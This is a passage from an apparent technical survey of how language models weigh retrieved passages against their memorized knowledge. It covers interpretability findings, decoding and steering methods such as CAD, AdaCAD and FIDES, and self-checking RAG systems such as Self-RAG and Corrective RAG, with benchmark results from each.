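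The attention heads that supported the remembered answer attended strongly to the text that contradicted it, so attention to a passage does not show that the answer came from that passage. This is a problem for tools that highlight the words a model attended to.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that some of the original prompts did not test a conflict between the false statement and the model's memory. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true word first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases, so in many of the others it may have had no correct memory to recall. After removing such prompts, the researchers confirmed the main findings for GPT-2 and Pythia.

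The results were weaker in other settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly supported the copied word, but support for the true word was spread over many heads. When the second sentence was a question instead of a repetition, the copied word's score fell sharply, which suggests that part of the original effect came from the model completing a repeated sentence. Altering the two GPT-2 heads also had little effect for subjects that were rare in the original prompts. More than half of those prompts were about vehicles or about computers and electronics.

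#### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for heads that favor one source in a larger set of models. A typical prompt stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. They call heads that push towards "Paris" memory heads and heads that push towards "Rome" context heads. To measure how much a single head matters, they did the following:

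1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with an "unknown word" marker in place of "Rome", and record the outputs again.
3. Return to the original prompt, but give one head its output from the second run and keep the others fixed.
4. Measure how far the gap between the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" changes.

This is already an intervention, since it alters a head and measures the effect. The researchers then switched off the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. These are the results on questions about capitals:

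| Model | Remembered answers, before and after | Passage answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| Average of eight models | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |

(The two columns come from separate experiments, each switching off different heads.) The heads therefore have a strong causal effect on the answers to these questions. The researchers chose them using only questions about capitals, and the effect on other subjects varied. On a set of questions about countries, the same method raised GPT-J's share of remembered answers only from 54.0% to 58.9%. Jin and colleagues also warn that the heads may have other functions, so switching them off could harm the model in untested ways.

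In another experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it. The model chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. When they blocked the flow of information from different parts of the prompt, the results indicated that the model was copying this answer from the statement that agreed with its memory. So even when a model prefers the answer it remembers, it can be copying that answer from the passage.

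Later work casts doubt on the idea that heads have fixed roles. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2025), Li and co-authors found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They also found that the combined effect of several interventions is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

#### Over-active feed-forward layers

Other researchers have looked for memory's influence in the feed-forward layers. *ReDeEP* (Sun and co-authors, 2024) presents a method for detecting unsupported answers from a model's internal states. According to *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *ReDeEP* suggests that some of these layers add remembered knowledge to the model's working state.

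*ParamMute*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, tests a related idea in Llama 3 8B. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of units, and the researchers count a unit as active if its value is above zero. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the activation ratio of layer $l$ is

$$R^l = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{active units in layer } l \text{ at token } t}{\text{all units in layer } l}$$

The ratio was higher for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones in layers 20 to 29, late in the network. This correlation is hard to interpret because of how the researchers labelled the answers. They asked the model each question five times without the passage and kept the most common answer if it appeared at least three times. They labelled that answer unfaithful if it contradicted the passage and faithful if it did not. Both groups therefore consist of remembered answers, so the higher ratio may be a sign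 of wrong memories, not of a model using its memory instead of a passage.

The researchers then reduced the activity of the selected layers in steps. Unfaithful answers became less probable as the activity fell and more probable when it was increased, so the layers do help to produce those answers. If the layers matter specifically for unfaithful answers, reducing their activity should leave faithful answers unaffected or make them more probable. The paper's appendix gives conflicting accounts of whether this happens, saying in one place that the reduction helps faithful answers and in another that it slightly harms them.

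The best evidence comes from what the model writes. The next table shows results, averaged over six datasets, for questions where the closed-book answer contradicted a correct passage. Some versions also had further training to rely on the passage. In every version with reduced activity, the researchers switched the chosen parts off completely.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
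|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Selected layers off | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Further training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Further training, selected layers off | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Further training, random layers off | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| Further training, attention off instead | 68.4% | 6.8% |

Without training, switching off the selected layers cut remembered answers by about two-fifths. Among the trained versions, the selected layers worked better than random ones, which suggests that the choice of layers matters, but the difference was only one percentage point, and switching off attention parts did almost as well. There is no comparison with random layers for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of its larger drop depended on choosing these layers. Huang and colleagues have shown that these layers contribute to remembered answers, but not that they are the main source.

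### Do these findings apply to large commercial models?

The interventions above used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, most of them old. Leading commercial models are unlikely to have close equivalents of these heads, because the pattern was already much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

The broader finding that the competition happens in the later layers is more likely to hold in other models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network in every model family, and Walters and colleagues saw late reversals in two newer open models. But both results come from observing models without intervening on them, and neither covers a leading commercial model.

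Most of these experiments examine a model just before it gives a one-word answer, but many commercial models now write long chains of reasoning first. They may quote a passage, compare it with something they remember and change their answer along the way, so there may be no single moment at which the model settles on one source. Separate tests are needed to show whether the written reasoning controls the answer, and a later section covers them.

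Companies can run these experiments on their own models, but outsiders generally can't, because they have no access to the parameters. Someone who builds a RAG system on a commercial model can still edit the documents, compare the answers with closed-book ones, and check by hand that the passages contain what the question asks for. A person using a chatbot with built-in search usually can't edit the pages it finds. They can check whether a cited page supports the answer, but that doesn't show that the model took the answer from the page.

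## Can reliance on the passage be adjusted while the model writes?

A developer can adjust the model's reliance on the passage as it writes if they have access to the model's scores or internal state. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Without retraining the model, a developer can compute the scores twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it, and combine them before the model picks its next token. Context-aware decoding and its successors act on every token, whereas Wu and colleagues' correction for ClashEval chose between two finished answers.

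### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD). If $s$ is the model's score for a token $y$, the new score is

$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\, s(y \mid \text{passage}) - \alpha\, s(y \mid \text{no passage})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary writing. In terms of probabilities, CAD multiplies each token's probability with the passage by a ratio, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

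$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y \mid \text{passage}) \left( \frac{p(y \mid \text{passage})}{p(y \mid \text{no passage})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a model is given a passage stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that it has won twice. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the model gives "Three" 0.6 and "Two" 0.4 with the passage, and 0.1 and 0.9 without it. At $\alpha = 1$, the weight of "Three" is 0.6 × 0.6/0.1 = 3.6 and the weight of "Two" is 0.4 × 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.18, so the probability of "Three" rises from 0.6 to about 0.95.

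This calculation does not depend on whether A is true. A page written before the 2022 final that falsely credited Argentina with a third title could produce the same four probabilities, and CAD would also raise the probability of the false answer to 0.95.

A model that always picks the most likely token would have chosen A here even without CAD. CAD can change the choice when the passage makes A more likely than before but still less likely than B. For example, if A had a probability of 0.4 with the passage and B had 0.6, CAD would raise A to 0.8.

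Among the models of 2023, CAD helped LLaMA 30B much more than FLAN-T5 11B. On NQ-Swap, the 2021 test with swapped names, LLaMA gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary writing and 37.7% with CAD. Its accuracy with unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 already followed the swapped passages 73.0% of the time. CAD raised this to 77.1% but lowered its accuracy with unaltered passages from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model's training on the same dataset. Newer models also follow passages readily, so they probably have less to gain from CAD than LLaMA did.

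### Varying the strength

CAD can pick a wrong word even when the passage and memory agree on the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 both with and without the passage, while the passage raises a wrong word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. At $\alpha = 1$, the right answer's weight stays at 0.95, but the wrong word's weight becomes 0.01 × 100 = 1, so CAD picks the wrong word.

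Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, therefore set $\alpha$ separately for each token, according to how far the two sets of probabilities differ. They measure this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities with and without the passage, and $M$ is their average, then

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y Q(y) \log_2 \frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

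In the Argentina example $\alpha$ is about 0.21, and "Three" rises only from 0.6 to 0.72. In the stray-word example $\alpha$ is close to zero and the right answer survives. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B, always with a passage:

| Questions | Ordinary writing | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (the swapped name counts as right) | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
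| TriviaQA | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Average of six datasets | 60.4% | 49.1% | 62.5% |

Across all the models and question sets, AdaCAD beat CAD by 14.2 points but beat ordinary writing by only 2.4, so most of its advantage over CAD comes from avoiding the damage CAD does.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tests these methods with passages that are related to the question but misleading. In one example, the question is when the Articles of Confederation took effect (1 March 1781), and the passage mentions only 1777 and 1780. The paper's own method, NWCAD, mostly chooses between the two runs instead of blending them. It uses the closed-book run when the two sets of probabilities are similar and that run is confident. Otherwise, it uses the run with the passage if that run is confident, and a CAD-style blend if it isn't.

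The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B under two scoring methods. Exact match requires the same words as the reference answer, apart from details such as punctuation. The other method uses GPT-4o mini to judge answers by their meaning.

| Method | Misleading passage, exact match | Misleading passage, judged | Helpful passage, exact match | Helpful passage, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 60.4% | 40.8% | 3.0% | 24.3% |
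| Ordinary writing with passage | 36.2% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 85.5% |
| CAD | 11.4% | 32.5% | 53.1% | 78.0% |
| AdaCAD | 31.4% | 48.5% | 55.4% | 86.1% |
| NWCAD | 66.0% | 52.2% | 64.1% | 86.2% |

CAD did worst with misleading passages under both kinds of scoring. NWCAD's large lead over ordinary writing nearly disappears when the judge scores the answers, so much of that lead probably comes from how the answers are worded. The judged scores seem to cover more questions, though, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. On a subset of 100 misleading passages, NWCAD's accuracy was 31%, compared with 29% for ordinary writing and 50% without a passage.

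A more robust finding is that NWCAD used the blend for only 1–2% of tokens, and removing it made little difference. If that holds more widely, the hard part is choosing which source to trust at each token, and the exact formula for mixing them matters much less.

#### FIDES

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, argue that the passage and memory compete at only a few tokens, mostly the ones that carry the answer. FIDES uses the CAD formula but sets $\alpha$ for each token from three measurements:

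- Opposition ($O$) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, as in AdaCAD.
- Shift ($S$) is the distance between the model's internal states in the two runs, averaged over its layers.
- Noise ($N$) is how much the prediction with the passage changes between the middle layer and the last, which the researchers read with the logit lens.

$$\alpha = \max\big(0.1,\; 1.5\,(0.5\,O + 0.3\,S + 0.2\,N)\big)$$

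On NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B gave the altered passage's answer 88.2% of the time with FIDES, 84.2% with AdaCAD, 81.6% with CAD and 70.2% with ordinary decoding. FIDES scored highest in all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

On this test, a model scores by repeating false claims from the passage. In one case, the passage gives Anthony Eden as Britain's prime minister in 1953, and the model scores by answering Eden, although its answer from memory is Churchill. The same answer would count as a failure on ClashEval. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can follow wrong evidence, and they present FIDES only as a way to make answers match the document.

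FIDES also did well on unaltered passages. Llama 3 8B got 80.6% of answers exactly right with FIDES, against 74.5% with ordinary writing and 66.8% with CAD. However, the paper reports an average $\alpha$ of 0.84 for answer tokens, while its formula gives at most 0.77 with the reported averages for opposition and shift, even if noise is at its maximum of 1. The evidence that FIDES concentrates on answer tokens therefore needs checking.

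### Pushing in either direction

CAD, AdaCAD and FIDES can only push a model towards the passage. CK-PLUG, which Bi and colleagues introduced in *Parameters vs. Context* (ICLR 2026), has a setting that lets the developer push the model towards either the passage or its memory. It detects conflict by measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. If adding the passage raises the entropy, CK-PLUG treats this as a conflict and reweights the passage and memory for that token according to the setting. However, a convincing false passage may make the model more certain, and CK-PLUG would then miss the conflict.

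CK-PLUG had mixed results when other researchers tested it. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers overlapped with the reference answers (F1) on six standard question sets. With CK-PLUG, the average F1 rose from 56.0 to 63.1 for Qwen3 1.7B but fell from 75.1 to 69.5 for Qwen3 8B.

#### Steering

Steering changes the model's internal state instead of its output probabilities. A steering direction is a list of numbers that a developer adds to that state to push the model's behavior one way or the other. Minder, Du and colleagues proposed one for sensitivity to the prompt's text in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2025). Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a direction that works across many kinds of conflict. They found it as follows:

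1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly closed-book in five different wordings, but answers wrongly after reading a false passage.
2. Run each question with and without the passage, and record the internal state at the last token of the prompt.
3. Average the states for each version, and find the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions (leaving out the final layer if it only reflects the chosen answer).
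4. Subtract the average with the passage from the average without it. The result is the direction $v$.

When the model answers a new question, the researchers change its state $h$ at that layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards memory, and a negative one pushes it towards the passage. These are the results on NQ-Swap:

| Model | Gave only memory's answer, before and after steering to memory | Gave only the passage's answer, before and after steering to the passage |
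|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The dial can shift the model towards its memory or towards the passage, but it often fails to produce the requested answer. On Llama, CK-PLUG reached 54.5% towards memory and 53.4% towards the passage, while Minder and colleagues' direction reached 53.5% and 52.3%, so the three methods perform similarly on that model.

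How well the direction transfers depends on the test. With a direction learned only from NQ-Swap, steering Llama towards memory raised its share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering towards the passage raised Llama's score on RGB from 62% to 82%, but RGB's passages are deliberately counterfactual. On CRAG, where the retrieved passages can be outdated or only partly relevant, the four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

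The direction may also mainly encode whether a passage is present, rather than a choice between sources, because it comes from comparing prompts that contain a passage with prompts that don't. Lou and colleagues checked this by building one direction from passages that agreed with memory and another from irrelevant passages. Both were very similar to the original (cosine similarity of about 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means identical). On ParaConflict, the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5% in this comparison, and the two alternatives raised it to 72.6% and 74.0%. Most of the effect on that dataset therefore doesn't require a conflict between the passage and memory, although conflict increases it.

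Leaving the steering on when there is no conflict lowers accuracy. On questions that a model always answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering towards memory reduced accuracy to between 81% and 98%, and steering towards the passage reduced it to between 86% and 92%.

### Learning when to adjust

SPARK trains small gates to make the adjustment for each token. Like *ParamMute*, it acts on the feed-forward layers, but instead of turning down a fixed set of them, it multiplies the output of every one by a gate value between 0 and 2:

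$$g = 2\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the internal state entering the layer, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. Every gate starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The rest of the model stays frozen, and the gates add less than 0.01% to its parameter count.

SPARK's training data for Qwen3 8B contained 7,216 questions where only the passage was right and 7,049 where only the model's memory was right. The model wrote several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning adjusted the gates to make correct answers more likely. Li and colleagues also tested SPARK on both kinds of conflict.

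| Qwen3 8B, average F1 over six datasets | Unmodified | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Only memory right | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Only the passage right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

This is the best evidence among these methods that a model can rely less on bad passages while still using good ones. But the bad passages were mostly irrelevant rather than false. The researchers picked retrieved text that resembled the question but did not contain the model's remembered answer. For a question about the footballer Joe Ford, for example, the passage described a different player, Peter Ford. The result may not hold for convincing passages that state a wrong answer.

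The gates also only partly distinguish the two cases. A simple classifier given only the gate values could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Where should the dial be set?

The main objection to all of these methods is that being able to turn a dial doesn't tell anyone where to set it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, make this precise by writing CAD and its relatives as a single formula:

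$$p_\tau(y) \propto p(y \mid \text{no passage})^{1-\tau}\; p(y \mid \text{passage})^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from memory, and at $\tau = 1$ it uses the passage normally. CAD sets $\tau = 1 + \alpha$. In the Argentina example, "Two" and "Three" are equally likely at $\tau \approx 0.84$, so the right setting is above 0.84 if the passage is true and below it if the passage is false. CAD and AdaCAD never set $\tau$ below 1, so they can't restore a correct answer from memory once the passage has made another answer more likely.

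Jiang and colleagues' own method moves $\tau$ to either side of 1. It compares the top token's probability with and without the passage, then pushes the output towards the passage if that probability is higher with it, and back towards memory if not. On questions where only memory was right, the method raised accuracy from below 6% to only 16–33% across four model families, without lowering accuracy on the other questions.

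Confidence is only a clue to which source is right. In the Argentina example, the top token has a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.9 without it, so this method would push the model towards "Two" whether the passage was true or false. Comparing confidence would also tend to favor the passage, as comparing raw probabilities did on ClashEval. A later section covers a proof and a test showing that we can't tell which source is right from the fact that they disagree.

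### Computation and access

Methods that compare the two runs roughly double the computation per token. On Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues measured 31 milliseconds per token for ordinary writing, 60 for CAD, 61 for AdaCAD and 65 for FIDES. Steering and SPARK should need much less computation to run because they use only one pass, although someone first has to find the direction or train the gates.

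Limited access to the model is a bigger obstacle for many developers. CAD and AdaCAD need the scores for possible next tokens, and Tao and Agrawal could not run such methods on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface does not provide them. FIDES, steering and SPARK also need the model's internal states. A developer who can only send text to a commercial model has to change the prompt, choose passages differently or check the answer.

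## Can a model check its own evidence and answers?

A model can catch some bad passages by checking them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a prompt warning that the passage might be wrong raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 10% to 46% when the passage was false. But many checks only test whether a passage is relevant or supports the answer, and a false passage can pass both tests. Checks that make a model trust passages less also lead it to reject some true ones.

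Most of these methods only send text to a model and read the reply, so they also work with commercial models. A system can place a check at four points:

1. Before searching, it decides whether the question needs a search.
2. After searching, it judges whether the passages are relevant and contain enough to answer the question.
3. After drafting an answer, it tests whether the passages support the draft.
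4. Before replying, it decides whether to answer or abstain.

Some systems also compare the retrieved passages with the model's memory. Without that comparison or a second source, a system is unlikely to detect that a relevant passage is false.

### Whether to search

Retrieved passages can make answers worse. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, list ChatGPT's accuracy with and without them:

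| Questions | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, rarely viewed subjects | 29.3% | 50.8% |
| TriviaQA | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| PubHealth (true or false health claims) | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 75.3% | 75.3% |

The PopQA questions here were about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views a month, so ChatGPT had probably memorized little about them. A system that searched only when answering those questions would have done better than one that always or never searched.

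Adaptive retrieval tries to choose, for each question, whether to answer with or without retrieved passages. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) lists 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues among these methods. Mallen and colleagues also created PopQA, whose subjects vary widely in popularity. Popularity is an obvious clue to what a model remembers, but a poor clue to whether the memory is still right. For example, ChatGPT wrongly denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, even though he was a well-known subject.

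### Self-RAG

Self-RAG trains a model to predict for itself whether a search would help. As it writes, the model also produces short verdicts, which Asai and colleagues call reflection tokens. There are four kinds:

| Token | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | whether a search would help with the next sentence | yes, no, continue |
| IsRel | whether a passage has useful information | relevant, irrelevant |
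| IsSup | whether the passage supports the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
| IsUse | how useful the response is | 5 (best) to 1 |

The system works through an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model predicts the Retrieve token. If the probability of "yes" is above a threshold (0.2 in most of the tests), the system searches.
2. The model reads each passage separately, judges its relevance and writes a candidate for the next sentence.
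3. It judges how well the passage supports that candidate, and how useful the candidate is.
4. The system scores the candidates, keeps the best two and continues from them.

The score adds the probability of the sentence to a weighted sum of the three verdicts:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{sentence}) + 1.0\,s_{\text{rel}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{use}}$$

Each $s$ is the probability of the best value for that token, divided by the total probability of all its values. In an invented example, one candidate has a probability of 0.5 and $s$ values of 0.9 for relevance, 0.4 for support and 0.8 for usefulness, so it scores 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.2. A second has a probability of 0.3 but $s$ values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, so it scores 2.4. The system ranks the second higher because its passage supports it better. As in the original RAG formula, no term measures whether the passage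 is true.

#### How the model learns the tokens

Ordinary text contains no reflection tokens, so Asai and colleagues had to add them to the training data:

1. GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token.
2. The researchers trained a critic, a copy of Llama 2 7B, to imitate those labels. For most kinds of token it agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time.
3. The critic added tokens to 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Where it predicted that a search would help, the researchers also inserted retrieved passages.
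4. They trained the final model, Llama 2 7B or 13B, to predict the answers and the tokens together.

The final model no longer needs the critic. Its verdicts are an imitation of an imitation of GPT-4's, so it could inherit GPT-4's mistakes.

These were the results in 2023. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that need long answers, and citation precision is the measure defined earlier.

| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ASQA citation precision |
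|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with passages | 38.2% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 2.9% |
| The same, trained on Self-RAG's data without passages or tokens | 48.7% | 57.3% | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 50.8% | 65.7% | 54.7% | 65.1% |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 66.9% |

That was impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, although ChatGPT scored higher on TriviaQA without retrieval (74.3%). Self-checking accounts for only part of Self-RAG's lead over the model in the second row, because that model had never seen retrieved passages in training. In a small review, human raters found the relevance and support verdicts mostly right.

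Self-RAG depends heavily on this training. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the Self-RAG procedure on an ordinary Llama 2 7B, which scored 29.0% on PopQA and 0.7% on PubHealth. This matters for later comparisons, because some use the name "Self-RAG" for something else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, report that Self-RAG did slightly worse than plain RAG (47.8% against 49.2%) on ConflictQA, a set of questions where the evidence conflicts with the model's memory. But every system they compared used GPT-4o mini, so their "Self-RAG" was almost certainly a prompt, and the result is little evidence about the trained model.

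### Corrective RAG

Corrective RAG leaves the answering model unchanged and gives the checking to a separate, much smaller one. Yan and colleagues trained this evaluator, which has 770 million parameters, to score how relevant a document is to a question on a scale from −1 to 1. Two thresholds, 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA, turn the scores into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What the system does |
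|---|---|---|
| Correct | at least one document scores above the upper threshold | cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences, drops the irrelevant strips and answers from the rest |
| Incorrect | every document scores below the lower threshold | discards them all, turns the question into keywords and searches the web |
| Ambiguous | all other cases | combines the filtered documents with web results |

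"Correct" is a misleading name, because the evaluator learned from examples of relevant and irrelevant documents, not true and false ones.

With Llama 2 7B, Corrective RAG raised accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9% on PopQA, from 48.9% to 59.5% on PubHealth and from 43.4% to 53.7% on ARC-Challenge. Adding it to the trained Self-RAG model raised PopQA accuracy from 54.9% to 61.8%.

Filtering out irrelevant strips of text seems to have contributed more to these gains than the three verdicts did. Removing any one verdict lowered Llama 2's PopQA score by at most 1.7 points, while removing the filtering lowered it by 5.1 points, to slightly below plain RAG. Extra web pages explain only part of the improvement, since plain RAG with web results added reached 52.2%.

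#### What the evaluator looks for

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, March 2026) found a smaller improvement. It kept the evaluator but used a newer answering model, Phi-3-mini, and searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Corrective RAG scored 54.4% on PopQA, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 85.2% compared with 84.8%, a difference of about five questions in a single run.

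Yalavarthi also measured how much each word contributed to the evaluator's score in nine examples. Names had the largest effect. When the question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his Wikipedia article and lowered that of a page on mitochondria. A factually correct document about who directed *Titanic* got a low score, possibly because the training data contained few film titles. Nine examples is a small sample, but if the evaluator relies on matching names, that would also explain why it rated 88.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions "Ambiguous", because science questions rarely name a person.

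The evaluator's verdicts did carry some information. In the reproduction, the system correctly answered 78.1% of the cases the evaluator labeled "Correct". Yalavarthi presents this as a 26.7-point improvement over plain RAG, but that figure compares the system's accuracy on the easiest questions, as judged by the evaluator, with plain RAG's accuracy on all questions. A fair comparison would use plain RAG's score on the same cases.

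Questions about a person's religion were an exception. Their most common verdict was "Correct", but the system answered only 5.0% of them correctly. The passages were probably about the right person but did not mention their religion.

### When the passages are relevant but incomplete

Relevance is therefore too weak a test. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether the passages contain enough information for a definite answer. They call the context sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages. For a question about Bob's birthplace, a passage saying that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it also says that all of her children were born there.

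The definition does not require $A'$ to be true, so a page that gives the wrong city for Bob's birth is still sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this because a working system has no answer key and can only judge what the passages contain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched human labels of sufficiency in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Passages also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages but only 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but they often answered wrongly when the passages were insufficient.

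Abstaining whenever a question's passages are insufficient would discard many good answers. Leading models answered 35–62% of these questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess, and for others the model supplied the missing fact from memory. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom.

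Joren and colleagues therefore combined sufficiency with the model's own confidence. A simple statistical model estimates the chance that an answer is wrong:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] = \sigma(a + b\,c + d\,u)$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $u$ is 1 if a separate model rates the passages as sufficient and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability. The researchers fit $a$, $b$ and $d$ to examples. The system abstains when this probability is above a threshold that the developer chooses.

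Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the multi-step Wikipedia questions, Gemma 27B gained more than 10% when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On Musique, a harder set where Gemma's overall accuracy was 18.4%, the label did not improve on confidence alone. Models that the researchers trained to reply "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

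### Comparing the passage with memory

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of using a model's own knowledge to decide whether to trust a retrieved passage. In rule-based methods, the system collects one answer without the passage and one with it, then applies a fixed rule to choose between them, using a confidence score or the model's verdict on one of the answers. In self-guided methods, the model is told that the passage may be wrong and decides for itself which answer to give, either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

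They paired each question once with a true passage and once with a false one. The questions came from six sets, including one with real mistakes from Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the true and false passages.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use the passage | 51.7% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| Rule: follow the passage if the model judges it correct | 63.5% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
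| Rule: keep the closed-book answer if the model judges it correct | 65.0% | 72.6% | 54.1% |
| Rule: keep the closed-book answer if its probability is high enough | 66.9% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| Better of the two self-guided methods | 69.5% | 78.1% | 55.7% |
| Upper limit, from closed-book accuracy | 79.5% | 85.4% | 73.7% |

The two GPT models did best when they made the decision themselves, while Llama did better with a rule. In one example, Llama correctly wrote that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. But it then accepted a passage that said Richard Daley had been mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years, and answered Philadelphia.

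Huang and colleagues conclude that models estimate confidence in their own knowledge better than confidence in a passage. Their results support this when confidence is measured by answer probabilities, since a rule based on the closed-book answer's probability beat one based on the passage-based answer's by 9 to 14 points. This fits ClashEval, where answers based on passages nearly always had high probabilities. But when the researchers asked the models for a verdict instead, judging the passage worked almost as well as judging the remembered answer.

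Good calibration alone would not make a rule work. Suppose a model is right on half of its questions and reports 50% confidence on every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

#### Astute RAG

Astute RAG has the model write down what it remembers before it compares sources:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. Developers can allow more than one.
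2. The system labels each passage as remembered or retrieved. The model then groups the passages that agree, identifies conflicts and drops irrelevant material. It can repeat this step.
3. The model produces an answer from each group and picks the most reliable, considering where the information came from, how many passages agree and how thorough they are.

According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence (2025)*, the model also takes its own confidence into account in the last step.

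Wang and colleagues first measured how much such a method could achieve with ordinary search results. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google. Its answers with and without the passages conflicted on 19.2% of questions. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts, and the answer from the passages was right in 52.6%. A judge that always chose the right one would therefore answer about nine more questions correctly per 100 than a model that always followed the passages.

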